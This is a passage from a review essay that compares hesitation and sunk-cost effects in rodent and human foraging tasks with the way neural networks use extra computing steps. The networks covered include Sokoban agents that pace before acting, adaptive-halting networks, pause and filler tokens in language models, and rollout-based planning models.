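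That last claim is hard to accept. The limit at the moment of comparison is 10 seconds on both trials, so it reflects the time remaining, not the time spent. An agent that accepts everything still quits when its willingness is low, so the trials that last through a long wait are those on which $W$ started high or drifted upward. Ott and colleagues had described this selection during the wait as well as the selection at entry. Redish and colleagues also found that sensitivity to time spent occurs mainly in bad deals, where the remaining delay exceeds the threshold. But the simulated agent showed the same pattern, so this finding doesn't help to decide between the explanations.

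The reply is more persuasive where it compares the model with individual animals. Redish and colleagues estimated the variation in each animal's starting willingness from how sharply its choices changed around the threshold. For 208 mice, the model could match the apparent sunk-cost effect only when it mispredicted how the chance of staying depends on the time remaining. For 15 newly tested rats, it got both wrong. The model therefore describes these animals poorly, but the objection does not depend on this model, because any lasting variation in motivation will tend to make the animals that have waited longest the most motivated.

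Ott and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle whether time already spent waiting makes an animal less likely to quit. While an animal waits, the experimenter would replace the remaining delay with a new one chosen at random. If animals that had waited longer were still less likely to quit, time spent would probably be the cause. In simulations, this test distinguished an agent with a built-in sunk-cost rule from one without. The test assumes that the old delay doesn't influence how the animal values the new one.

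Evidence from other tasks doesn't remove the difficulty. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* looked for a sunk-cost effect in lever-pressing mice by comparing trials according to the number of presses already made and the number remaining, but a mouse that has made many presses is also likely to be motivated. In people, Bogdanov (2026) notes that direct attempts to replicate an apparent effect of past mental effort have failed.

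### People waiting for videos

The first human version, Web-Surf, has no maze. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* describes a task in which people have 30 minutes to collect four-second video clips. The clips come from four categories, typically kittens, bike accidents, landscapes and dancing, which repeat in a fixed order. A download bar shows the delay, and people can wait for the clip or skip it. Movie Row is the virtual track on which Huynh and colleagues measured pauses and turns. In their Candy Row, a machine beside the computer dispenses real sweets.

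People and rodents face much the same choice in these tasks. Both meet four kinds of reward in a repeating order, learn each delay only on arrival, and can accept or skip the offer, or quit in the two-stage versions. Like rodents, people have thresholds, and these agree with how they rank and rate the videos.

The loss from waiting is harder to match. A hungry mouse that wastes its hour eats less that day, whereas a student who wastes half an hour misses some videos. In the first version of Movie Row, the session ended once a participant had received every combination of video and delay, or after 40 minutes. Waiting for one video therefore did not necessarily mean missing a later one, and mainly made the session longer. Some online participants preferred long delays because they could do something else in the meantime. Huynh and colleagues responded by showing numbers during the delay and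 asking participants to pick out the most recent one at the end. A wrong answer delayed the video by another three seconds.

Rodents also get far more practice, since they run the task for many days while people usually take part once. Redish and colleagues therefore could not estimate sunk-cost sensitivity for each person separately. The result about bad deals was also less consistent in people, as it was clear in two online samples but not in the original group tested in person ($p = 0.27$).

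Redish and colleagues report that people's sensitivity to the time already spent disappeared when they also had to watch for a subtle change in a button's colour. This may bear on the dispute about sunk costs, because a bias that arose only from motivation at the start should have survived the distraction. But distracted people may also have stopped reconsidering their choice, in which case there would be little selection during the wait.

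### A delay that rats set for themselves

In the spatial delay-discounting task, each choice of the large reward lengthens its delay by a second, and each choice of the small reward shortens that delay by a second. Papale and colleagues found the most VTE when rats were adjusting the delay. *Aging impairs deliberation and behavioral flexibility in inter-temporal choice* used the same task to study older rats.

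If the delay starts at 20 seconds and the rat prefers about 7, it must visit the small-reward side 13 more times than the large-reward side. After that, it can alternate sides to keep the delay between 7 and 8 seconds. A rat could do all of this without thinking about later laps, by taking the large reward whenever its delay is 7 seconds or less and the small one otherwise. The same behavior also looks like a plan that runs over many laps, in which the rat accepts less food now to shorten the wait for the large reward later.

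The rule does require the rat to know the current delay, but unlike Restaurant Row, the maze has no tone that signals the delay at the choice point. While the rat keeps visiting the small-reward side, the delay on the other side falls without the rat experiencing it. A rat that remembered only its last wait of 20 seconds would have no reason to go back. The rat must either keep a running estimate of the delay or try the other side now and then. The VTE during adjustment could accompany an attempt to work out the delay, although the rat might do so by updating a single number. Papale (2015), in *Hippocampal Representations on the Spatial Delay Discounting Task*, considers the timing of VTE consistent with deliberation and finds support in recordings from the hippocampus.

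### Why a choice at the threshold need not involve simulation

Researchers still use the two-zone task to tell first decisions from changes of mind. In 2025, *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex* used it to study mice whose prefrontal neurons produced an added RNA molecule. In the same year, *Simultaneous two-color imaging with a dual-channel miniscope in freely behaving mice* used Restaurant Row to check how mice behaved with a miniature microscope on their heads. Researchers could time such recordings to the offer zone, where the animal has heard the delay but has not yet committed.

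The choices alone do not show whether the animal simulates an outcome while deciding. A mouse could store one limit for each restaurant, such as 18 seconds for cherry and 14 for banana, and compare the delay signaled by each tone with that limit. It would skip long delays, hesitate near the limit and occasionally make mistakes, all without representing the wait or the taste of the food.

An experimenter could make this explanation less likely by feeding the mouse banana pellets until it no longer wanted them and then putting it on the track. If the mouse had only stored limits, it would accept banana offers as before until it tasted the pellets there again. If it predicted the food, it should refuse more banana offers on its first lap. But that prediction would only require remembering which flavour the restaurant serves. The food is one choice away, so the mouse has little reason to work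 out a longer sequence of actions.

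## Game-playing networks that pace before they act

A mouse in the offer zone hears a tone, and a rat at a fork can look down the corridors, so either animal might pause to take in more information. A network that plays Sokoban receives the whole board as input before its first move, so waiting gives it no new information. If it plays better after a delay, the improvement must come from further computation on that input.

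### How the DRC agent processes a board

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built the DRC agent from standard components, without any structure modelled on a planning algorithm. Its core is a stack of convolutional LSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with learned gates that control how much of its earlier activity it keeps. In a convolutional layer, the same small filter is applied at every square of the board, updating the square's numbers from its own and those of its eight neighbours. The layers run one after another, so DRC(3,3), which has three layers and updates each of them three times per move, does nine rounds of computation before it chooses an action.

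Information spreads through these filters by one square per round, or nine squares per move. That is enough to cross the eight-by-eight board, but a route around walls can be much longer. If the network built a 30-square route from one end, one square per round, it would need more than three moves' worth of updates. Every square also receives the average and maximum of each number over the whole board, which bypasses the square-by-square spread, but these values do not indicate where they came from. So a delay could plausibly help this network with long routes.

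*Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) is the first version of the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues. The team trained a DRC(3,3) network for about two billion steps and tested it on new levels from three sets that Guez and colleagues had prepared. The medium set consists of levels that a weaker network had failed to solve in ten attempts, and the hard set consists of levels that a stronger network had failed to solve. The DRC(3,3) network solved 99.3 percent of ordinary levels, 76.6 percent of medium levels and 42.8 percent of hard levels.

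### Judging planning by behaviour

Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent without an explicit model could plan, and they judged this by its behavior. They imagined a network trained to imitate a planning program so well that it chose nearly the same moves. A definition of planning that requires explicit simulation might still exclude this network. They proposed instead that a planning agent should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time to think.

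The DRC agent did well on new levels, solving 99 percent of ordinary ones, compared with 83 percent for an agent with a built-in simulator. It was trained on levels with four boxes, and when three more were added, its success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points. The rate for a smaller version, with one layer and one update per move, fell by 18.5 points. The larger network also needed less data. After training on 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on those it had practised, while the smaller version did 33.5 points worse.

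These results rule out memorized solutions, but good heuristics would also work on new levels. A ResNet, a network that starts computing afresh on every move, solved 96 percent of the ordinary levels. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that ResNets and DRC agents that did equally well on ordinary levels also did about equally well on harder ones. Carrying computation over from move to move therefore doesn't seem to help the DRC agent on harder levels beyond making it a better player overall.

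Improvement with extra thinking time is a more specific sign of planning. Guez and colleagues gave trained networks up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level. The extra steps raised the success rate of five DRC networks, each tested on 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, by about 5 percentage points. They did not help an LSTM without the spatial layout.

Later papers usually give this gain as 4.7 percentage points, but they disagree about the number of thinking steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) attributes the 4.7-point gain to Guez and colleagues using ten steps, while the later version of the paper by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues attributes it to Guez and colleagues using six. The original paper by Guez and colleagues gives only "about 5%". The 4.7 figure comes from the replication by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, where six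 thinking steps raised success on 50,000 medium levels from 76.6 to 81.3 percent.

### What the extra steps change

The net gain combines new successes with new failures. The network solved 6.9 percent of all levels only with six thinking steps, and 2.2 percent only without them. The extra steps thus let it solve about 29 percent of the levels it had failed, but made it fail about 3 percent of those it had solved. They also led to shorter solutions on many levels that it could solve either way.

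Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspected that without the extra time the network sometimes starts greedily, pushing the nearest boxes onto their targets in a way that blocks the others. In one such level, it first pushes a box one square to the right, and by the time it has dealt with the next box, a third can no longer reach its target. After six thinking steps, it starts with a different box and solves the level. On levels that it solved only with the extra time, it took longer to place each of the first three boxes.

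Pacing might simply give the network a few more updates for its activity to settle before it chooses, which is a less demanding explanation than foresight. At the start of every level, its hidden state is blank and it must act after only three updates.

The effect appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that it shrank because the medium levels became easier for the network and because the network learned to get thinking time for itself by pacing.

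### Walking in circles

On one level, the network paced before pushing any box. When it was forced to think for six steps first, it went straight to the first box and then played the same solution as before. To find out how common pacing was, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded every cycle in which the puzzle returned to an earlier state. After they removed redundant cycles, 13,702 remained on the medium levels, and most began in the first five steps. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75 percent of these early cycles.

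They then replaced each cycle with the same number of thinking steps. On at least 60 percent of levels, the network then went through the same states as it had after the original cycle for at least 30 steps, the median length of a whole solution on the training levels. In 82 percent of cases, the network did not start a new cycle for as many steps as the old one had lasted. In most cases, the walking itself seems to contribute little, since standing still has the same effect. It would be useful to test waits shorter than the cycle. If one thinking step worked as well as four, then the need for four steps of computation probably wasn't the reason the network circled.

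Training should produce such circles only where they help a good deal, because they cost more than the penalty of 0.1 points per step suggests. The training method also discounts rewards by 3 percent for every step that they come later. Take a level that the network would solve in 30 steps with probability $p$, and suppose that a circle of four steps changes this probability to $q$. Counting only the 10 points for finishing and the penalty for the circle itself, which comes to 0.38 after discounting, the circle pays if

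$$10 \times 0.97^{34}\, q - 0.38 > 10 \times 0.97^{30}\, p$$

If the network would solve a level half the time without circling, a circle is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success above 67 percent, and if the network would already succeed nine times out of ten, a circle cannot increase its expected reward. A network that circled at the start of every level would lose reward, so training should favour one that circles mainly on levels where the extra updates help a lot.

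*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) considers the general case of an agent that can take "thinking" actions, which change only its internal state. According to this analysis, training on reward can produce these actions because they improve the choice the agent finally makes, but only if the agent starts out with useful behaviours that thinking can trigger. This fits the DRC agent reasonably well, since extra updates already helped it early in training. The theory doesn't require the triggered behaviour to involve predicting the future.

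### Circles that look like indecision

Some cycles result from a change in the network's preference rather than from planning. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which the character could take either of two equally good paths to a box. The network went right for three steps, walked back to the start and then went left, wasting six steps. A rat might similarly turn back at a fork when two habits compete.

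Forced thinking steps cannot easily distinguish such indecision from a purposeful delay. The detour would disappear whether the network's preference settled during the wait or the network no longer needed to pace. The substitution test has the same weakness.

The smaller DRC agent, with one layer and one update per move, also paces, but extra thinking steps removed only about 60 percent of its early cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues take this as a sign that more of its cycles are accidental. They may be right, but six thinking steps give this agent only six updates, compared with eighteen for DRC(3,3), so some of the remaining cycles may occur because it needs more time. A ResNet would be a useful comparison because it carries no activity from one move to the next. It therefore cannot gain computing time by walking in a circle, so any circles it makes must have another cause.

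### Making waiting cheaper

For a better test, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network in a version of the game where it could wait, at a lower penalty than for a move. The network then waited instead of pacing, and the total number of steps it spent either waiting or moving in cycles stayed about the same.

The result best fits the explanation that training preserved the circles because the extra updates improved play. In that case, the network should switch to whichever way of getting those updates loses the least reward, and use about as many as before. Probes also suggest that the network's plan improves faster during cycles than at comparable moments elsewhere. If the circles had come from indecision between two routes, reducing the penalty for waiting should have made little difference, because the network would still have set off in one direction and come back. If they had been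 a harmless habit left over from early training, there would be no reason for waits to replace them, because even a wait with no penalty delays every later reward.

However, the retrained network solved only 60 percent of levels, down from 70, although a lower penalty for waiting should if anything have helped. The lower penalty may have encouraged the network to stand still instead of exploring early in training. The two networks therefore differ in more than how they delay, and the weaker one may have needed a different amount of thinking time. A retrained network that solved as many levels as the original would give stronger evidence that the waits serve the same purpose as the circles.

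A delay can be purposeful in this sense without anything like a decision to stop and think. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect from the network's activity whether the network was in a cycle. They scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of cases found with the share of detections that are correct. It reached 31 percent, compared with 13 percent for always predicting a cycle. The network therefore seems to have little or no record that it is pacing, at least in a form this kind of probe can read.

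### Thinking time and search

On medium levels, most of the gain from extra thinking steps comes within the first six, and the gain fades beyond 16. On collections of levels from other sources, many of them larger than those in training, any benefit usually came within two to four steps. However, the network needed 128 steps to solve one large level, and it solved another with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more. If a search program kept the best solution it had found, searching longer would never make it fail a level it could already solve.

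Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also compared the network with A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* gives each position it reaches a score,

$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the number of moves so far and $h$ an estimate of what remains, and it always continues from the position with the lowest score. Here $h$ was the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target, counted in rows and columns and ignoring walls. A box two rows and three columns from its nearest target thus adds 5. The algorithm finds the shortest solution, and it also provides a measure of how much searching the level required, namely the number of positions it had to expand.

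Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer shortest solutions. But the number of thinking steps had only a weak, noisy relation to the number of positions that A\* expanded. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the network and A\* use different heuristics, so a level that leads one into many dead ends may lead the other into few. It is also possible that the network doesn't go through alternatives one by one. A long corridor requires many moves but offers few choices, so A\* gets through it with little searching. If the network extends a route square by square, the corridor should still take the network time.

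The effect of length could also arise without the network considering any sequence of future moves. The network could label each square with its distance from the targets, working outward one square at a time, and then push each box toward lower numbers. Boxes farther from the targets would need more updates, so extra time would help. Guez and colleagues tested a network designed to spread values over the board in a similar way, and it solved only 56 percent of ordinary levels. Distances alone are therefore unlikely to explain how the DRC agent plays, though they could still account for part of what it gains from a delay.

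The network can also compute while it walks. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban agents that carry activity from one move to the next (recurrent agents) with agents that do not. The recurrent agents stopped improving once they had two to four layers of computation within each move, while in the largest tests the others were still improving at sixteen. This suggests that recurrent agents spread their computation over several moves. A network that doesn't circle in a level may therefore still have planned on its way to the first box. Pacing might also disappear in a network that can get more updates another way. The network in *Looped Actor* (2026), for example, learns to vary its number of internal iterations with the state of the game.

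### The same tests in rats

Experimenters have much less control over a rat's hesitation. Laps with VTE also differ from laps without it in whatever made the rat hesitate. In Santos-Pata and Verschure's virtual maze, for example, people who looked around more took longer routes, probably because they didn't know the way. Someone who only watched a Sokoban network might find that it fails more often after circling and conclude that circling does harm, when it may just circle on harder levels. Forced thinking steps avoid this problem because the same network can play the same level twice from the same starting state, whereas a rat remembers its first run.

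An experimenter could force a rat to pause by closing a gate at the choice point. But the rat might spend the time sniffing at the gate, whereas a thinking step makes the network carry out exactly the updates it would carry out on a move. Removing a pause without changing anything else is harder still. If the experimenter hurries a rat past the choice point, the rat may choose badly because it had too little time or because the experimenter frightened it.

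Penalizing hesitation is easier, and Restaurant Row already does this for time spent in the offer zone. To get closer to the retraining test, an experimenter could add a platform before the fork of a maze and stop the session clock while the rat stands on it. If rats hesitate because they need time to decide, they should learn to pause on the platform and then run through the fork, with about the same total delay as before. If they hesitate because seeing the two arms triggers competing responses, they should still stop at the fork.

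## Networks given extra computing steps

Thinking steps help the DRC agent solve Sokoban levels, as we would expect if it plans. But extra computation also helps networks with problems that require no planning, such as adding numbers or recalling a fact. If such gains are common, the gain in Sokoban is weak evidence of planning. Networks designed to take extra steps show how common these gains are.

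### Learning when to stop

An ordinary recurrent network makes one update for each input, however hard the input is. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the network vary this number. After each update, an added unit produces a halting value between 0 and 1. The network keeps updating on the same input until these values add up to at least $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant (0.01 in the experiments). With $h_n$ for the halting value after update $n$, the number of updates $N$ and the remainder $R$ are

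$$N = \min\Big\{n' : \sum_{n=1}^{n'} h_n \geq 1 - \epsilon\Big\}, \qquad R = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h_n$$

Suppose the halting values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. They add up to 0.5 after two updates and 1.1 after three, so the network stops after the third. The third update gets a weight of 0.5, the remainder needed to bring the total to 1. The network's output is the average of its outputs after the three updates, weighted by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It averages its internal states in the same way before the next input arrives.

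Without a penalty, such a network would tend to compute for as long as possible, because more steps mean fewer errors. Graves therefore added a ponder cost of $N + R$ for each input, which in this example is $3 + 0.5 = 3.5$. Training multiplies the ponder cost by a time penalty $\tau$ and adds the result to the network's prediction error. If the first halting value rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the remainder would fall to 0.4 and the ponder cost to 3.4, so training can shorten the delay gradually. The penalty works much like the one for each step in Sokoban, and Graves found the network's behaviour quite sensitive to the size of $\tau$.

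In one task, the network received a row of up to 64 digits, each either 1 or −1, and had to report whether the number of 1s was odd. With a single update, it was wrong almost 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With adaptive computation time and a low enough penalty, the mean error fell below 5 percent. The successful networks took more steps for longer rows, roughly in proportion to the number of digits. These extra steps cannot be evidence that the network predicts anything, because the answer depends only on digits it already has, whereas a rat that pauses longer over a harder choice may seem to be looking further ahead.

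Graves also trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. The networks took extra steps at the spaces between words, and more at commas and full stops, perhaps to predict the next word or clause. Yet the extra steps barely improved the predictions. The networks took no extra steps on random ID numbers, which are hard to predict no matter how much computation is used. So the number of extra steps depended both on uncertainty and on whether more computation would help. One could look for the same difference in rats by testing whether, after long training, they still hesitate at a fork where the food changes sides at random and thinking cannot help.

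A network's halting values can also be misleading about how it uses its steps. In a variant that penalized only the expected number of steps, networks gave most of the weight to the first step and very little to the last, but made the numbers in the last state so large that it still dominated the weighted average.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, treat the halting value $\lambda_n$ as the probability of stopping at step $n$, given that the network has not stopped before:

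$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1 - \lambda_j)$$

The values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 now give probabilities of 0.2, 0.24 and 0.336 that the network stops at the first, second and third steps, leaving a probability of 0.224 that it continues. Its answer is the output at the step where it stops, with no averaging across steps. Banino and colleagues trained the network on the odd-or-even task with up to 48 digits and tested it on 49 to 96. It was almost perfect, while a network using Graves's method did no better than chance. It used about five steps, compared with about three on an easier version of the task.

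PonderNet thus succeeds in new situations and makes good use of extra time, two of the signs of planning that Guez and colleagues proposed. They intended these signs for agents that act, but PonderNet has no actions to choose between. Its results show that any procedure a network learns to repeat can produce them.

### Pauses in language models

Most large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, using a mechanism called attention to draw on the vectors of earlier tokens. The model predicts the next token from the last vector in the top layer. If $K$ tokens come before the answer, each layer therefore computes $K$ vectors before the model starts to answer.

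In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added $M$ pause tokens after the question and ignored the model's output until the last pause. For a question of $K$ tokens, this gave the model $K + M$ vectors per layer. Like a thinking step in Sokoban, a pause token adds computation without new information. They trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. During pretraining on web text, they put pauses at a random 10 percent of positions. They then fine-tuned the models on each task, with 10 or 50 pauses before the answer.

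The larger model's score rose from 36.4 to 55.9 percent on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question (the abstract gives the gain as 18 points). It rose by 8 points on CommonsenseQA and by 1 point, from 7.5 to 8.5 percent, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are the better results of the two pause lengths, so they may slightly overstate the benefit. The pauses helped most with finding an answer in a text and very little with problems that require several steps, which is not what one would expect if they mainly helped the model to think ahead. However, a model this small may be too weak at mathematics to benefit.

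The gains mostly required pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning. With pauses only in fine-tuning, the SQuAD score rose to 40.2 percent and the GSM8K score fell to 6.9 percent. With pauses only in pretraining, the SQuAD score reached just 38.4 percent, so most of the SQuAD gain came from the delay before the answer rather than from better pretraining. Adding full stops to a model without any pause training did not help.

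Fact recall also improved. The larger model's score rose from 23.6 to 26.9 percent on Natural Questions and from 13.7 to 16.0 percent on Web Questions, although the second gain is little larger than the variation between training runs. The model had to answer from what it had learned, without a text to consult. Answering a question such as where someone was born doesn't require predicting the result of any action. The pauses may have helped the model find the fact or combine the words of the question.

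### A model that sets its own delay

Goyal and colleagues chose the number of pauses themselves. Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Breath*, trained models to delay where it would help, which is closer to what a rat does at a fork. At each step the model can predict the next token or produce an output that means "don't know", which gives it another step. With at most two steps, let $d$ be the probability of "don't know" at the first, $t_1$ and $t_2$ the probabilities that the model gives the right token at each step, and $\gamma$ a discount for answering late. Training increases the expected accuracy

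$$A = (1-d)\,t_1 + d\,\gamma\, t_2$$

so it favours delay whenever $\gamma t_2 > t_1$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the model would be right half the time after a pause, waiting pays only if it would be right less than 49.5 percent of the time without one. Training makes much the same trade-off when it preserves pacing in Sokoban. What the model computes during the delay doesn't enter the formula.

Galashov and colleagues tested this on Gemma, a family of language models from Google. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that actually follows. The four-billion-parameter model reached 10.67 without pauses, 10.36 with three fixed pauses after every token and 10.13 when it could decide when to answer. On GSM8K, fixed pauses raised accuracy from 47.6 to 53.2 percent, and letting the model decide when to answer raised it only slightly more, to 53.9.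 Fixed pauses helped even though they were first introduced in fine-tuning. Galashov and colleagues suggest that this differs from the earlier result because they put pauses after every token and gave each pause in a row its own identity.

The model rarely waited after "didn", where the continuation is obvious, and waited longer after plural nouns such as "patients" and "devices". It didn't wait longer after strings of digits, much as Graves's networks took no extra steps on ID numbers. Three pauses followed every token whether the model used them or not, and "don't know" determined which of its four outputs counted. The model is therefore better described as having learned when its answer was ready than as having learned to stop and think.

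Predicting the next word is not enough to count as planning, though it is look-ahead in a loose sense. When the model pauses after "patients", it might be comparing where several possible sentences would lead, or it might only be working out from the preceding paragraph who the patients are. The length of the pause is consistent with both explanations.

### Width and depth

Pause tokens add parallel computation to a transformer, while repeating its layers also adds sequential steps. A transformer with 24 layers computes 2,400 vectors before it answers a 100-token question. Ten pause tokens raise this to 2,640, but the longest chain of updates that each depend on the previous one is still 24, because all the positions in a layer work in parallel. Running the whole stack twice instead gives 4,800 vectors and a chain of 48. Researchers call a model that repeats its layers a looped transformer.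 Some versions include a learned router that sets how many times the layers repeat for each token.

Written reasoning also adds depth, because the model reads each word it has written before it computes the next. Ten words give a chain of roughly 240 updates. Newer methods try to add this depth without the words. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) describes a 2024 method that feeds the model's last internal vector back in as its next input. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) uses abstract tokens that have no meaning to a human reader as the reasoning.

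Width helps most with computations that do not depend on one another. Goyal and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with enough parameters can perform certain tasks made up of many independent computations only if it has pause tokens. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) compare transformers that have a fixed number of layers with logical circuits. If such a transformer stores its numbers with fixed precision, it can compute only part of a class called AC⁰ without pauses, but the whole class with enough of them. AC⁰ contains the functions that fixed-depth circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates can compute when the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. London and Kanade also found that two-layer transformers learned the odd-or-even task with pause tokens but apparently could not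 without them. Graves's network had solved the same kind of task by repeating its updates, so networks can sometimes use either width or depth for the same problem.

Looped models also benefit from more steps on tasks that don't require looking ahead. Banino and colleagues tested their halting method in a looped transformer that had to connect separate memories. After learning that A goes with B and B with C, it had to connect A with C. It was right 97.9 percent of the time, compared with 85.6 percent for an earlier looped model that used Graves's method. Connecting two memories takes several steps, but none of them needs to represent an action.

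Planning can use both parallel and sequential computation. In the maze with two forks, a network could evaluate the four routes side by side, which takes width. Simulating the turns within each route in order takes depth, because the second turn starts where the first one leads. However, depth does not have to grow with every turn. A network with enough width could join single moves into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, and cover a route of 32 moves in five rounds. A Sokoban thinking step adds depth because the hidden state carries over from one update to the next, while pause tokens add none. The gain from thinking steps is therefore slightly better evidence of step-by-step simulation than the gain from pause tokens.

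### Dots before the answer

Filler tokens are ordinary symbols, such as dots or a counting sequence, that experimenters insert where a model would otherwise answer at once. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without, but larger models might. Recent large models do benefit, even without training on filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two models with publicly available parameters, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54 to 72 percent on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31 to 61 percent on systems of equations. Filler placed before the question did not help.

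Brauer and colleagues then passed the activity at the dots through the model's own output stage to see which number it most resembled. When a question asked for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the first number (74) tended to appear at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. If the model answered correctly, the sum (80) appeared in the last layers just before the answer. If it answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

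The researchers also took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced the model's stored activity at the dots in one question with the activity from the other. The other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. In the task with two facts, replacing the activity at only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93 percent of the effect of replacing it at all the dots.

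This is strong evidence about what a network does with extra time, because it identifies what the network computes and shows that the answer depends on it. But the computation isn't planning, because the atomic number of tungsten is not a future state and the model doesn't compare it with the outcome of another action. Evidence that a network uses a represented quantity to produce its answer supports planning only if that quantity is a possible future or its value.

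Extra computing steps can sometimes help a model without being used to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds of filler on the model Qwen3-235B. Every kind helped it count the variables in a piece of code, and none helped with nested arithmetic. The kinds that harmed multiplication most when the prompt contained no worked examples helped it most when the prompt contained ten. Without examples, some of the gain in multiplication remained even when the experimenters blocked the filler's access to all earlier text, including the question, so that part of the gain could not have come from work on the question during the filler. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention, or the position of the answer.

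The effect also varies between models. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that full stops worked best for a small model on one set of questions and line breaks on another. It also found that smaller models tended to benefit from almost any filler, whereas Goyal and colleagues had found that their smaller model gained nothing on SQuAD. A gain from one kind of delay in one network is therefore a poor guide to how other networks use extra steps.

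### From a gain to a plan

How far a gain should raise confidence in planning depends on how often it would occur without planning:

$$\frac{P(\text{planning} \mid \text{gain})}{P(\text{no planning} \mid \text{gain})} = \frac{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{planning})}{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{no planning})} \times \frac{P(\text{planning})}{P(\text{no planning})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of planning networks and 60 percent of other networks improve with extra steps. Someone who initially gave a network a 50 percent chance of planning should raise that to 60 percent after seeing it improve. Improvement on parity, fact recall and addition suggests that the figure for other networks is substantial. A network that does not improve may still be planning, because it may already have had enough time.

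An experimenter could get better evidence in Sokoban by using two boards that differ only in a distant wall that changes which first push is correct. During the thinking steps, before the first push, the network's activity should come to represent a route that takes account of the wall.

The experimenter would then have to change that represented route, preferably by altering only its distant part so that it seemed to run into a wall, and leaving the activity for the first push alone. Copying all the activity from one board to the other would not be enough, because it could carry over an existing preference for the first push. If altering the distant part made the network switch to the other push, the predicted obstacle would have influenced the choice. If the network made the same push, the extra steps might still have improved its play, but there would be no sign that it used this prediction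 to choose.

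## Networks that learn when to imagine a future

A network's extra computing steps are hard to interpret when nobody knows what they do. Some researchers avoid this problem by building networks that can either move or pause to simulate a possible future. Such a pause is look-ahead by design, and it becomes planning once the network has learned to act on the result. Researchers can therefore use these networks to see how pausing to plan appears in behavior, and to check whether people and rats pause in the same way.

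Two 2017 papers, by Hamrick et al. and Pascanu et al., described agents that could delay an action in order to think. The agent in Pascanu et al. could also branch its imagined sequences, which improved its performance. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) brought the idea to neuroscience with a maze game that both people and networks could play.

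### Moving or imagining

The game takes place on a four-by-four grid with walls and one hidden goal. A player who leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the opposite side. After finding the goal, the player is moved to a random square and has to get back to the goal, repeating this as many times as possible within 20 seconds. Then a new maze begins, with new walls and a new goal.

Jensen and colleagues trained their network by meta-reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent adapts to a maze by changing its connection strengths, or weights, whereas in meta-reinforcement learning, training over many mazes sets the weights so that the network can adapt to a new maze through its activity alone. They trained the network for eight million episodes, with mazes drawn from about 270 million possibilities, and then froze the weights. After that, only the activity of the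 network's 100 recurrent units could hold information about where it had found the goal.

At every step the network selects one of the four moves or a rollout, which is an imagined sequence of moves. A move takes 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds and a rollout takes 120 milliseconds, or 0.3 times as long.

A rollout starts from the network's real position. An internal model, learned during training, supplies the most likely location of the goal. The network then samples a move from its policy, the probabilities it currently gives to each move, and the internal model predicts which square the move would lead to. The network processes that square as if it had arrived there and samples the next move. The rollout ends when it reaches the imagined goal or after eight moves. The network then continues from its real position and earlier hidden state, with the list of imagined moves and a signal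 for whether they reached the goal as additional inputs.

These inputs change the hidden state, and the hidden state determines the policy. Jensen and colleagues compare the change to a standard learning rule, the policy gradient, applied to activity instead of weights. If $\tau$ is the imagined sequence, $R$ its imagined reward and $b$ a baseline for comparison, the rule would change the hidden state $h$ by

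$$\Delta h \propto (R - b)\,\nabla_h \log P(\tau)$$

The last factor is the direction in which $h$ must change to make the sequence more probable. A rollout therefore makes its moves more likely if it does better than the baseline and less likely if it does worse. The effect lasts at most until the next maze, when the hidden state returns to its starting value.

This is planning in the strict sense, since the network predicts an outcome and that prediction changes its choice. It may not be search, because Jensen and colleagues expect that several rollouts in a row mostly revise one policy step by step. They did not test whether the network also stores the separate sequences and compares them.

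### When a pause pays

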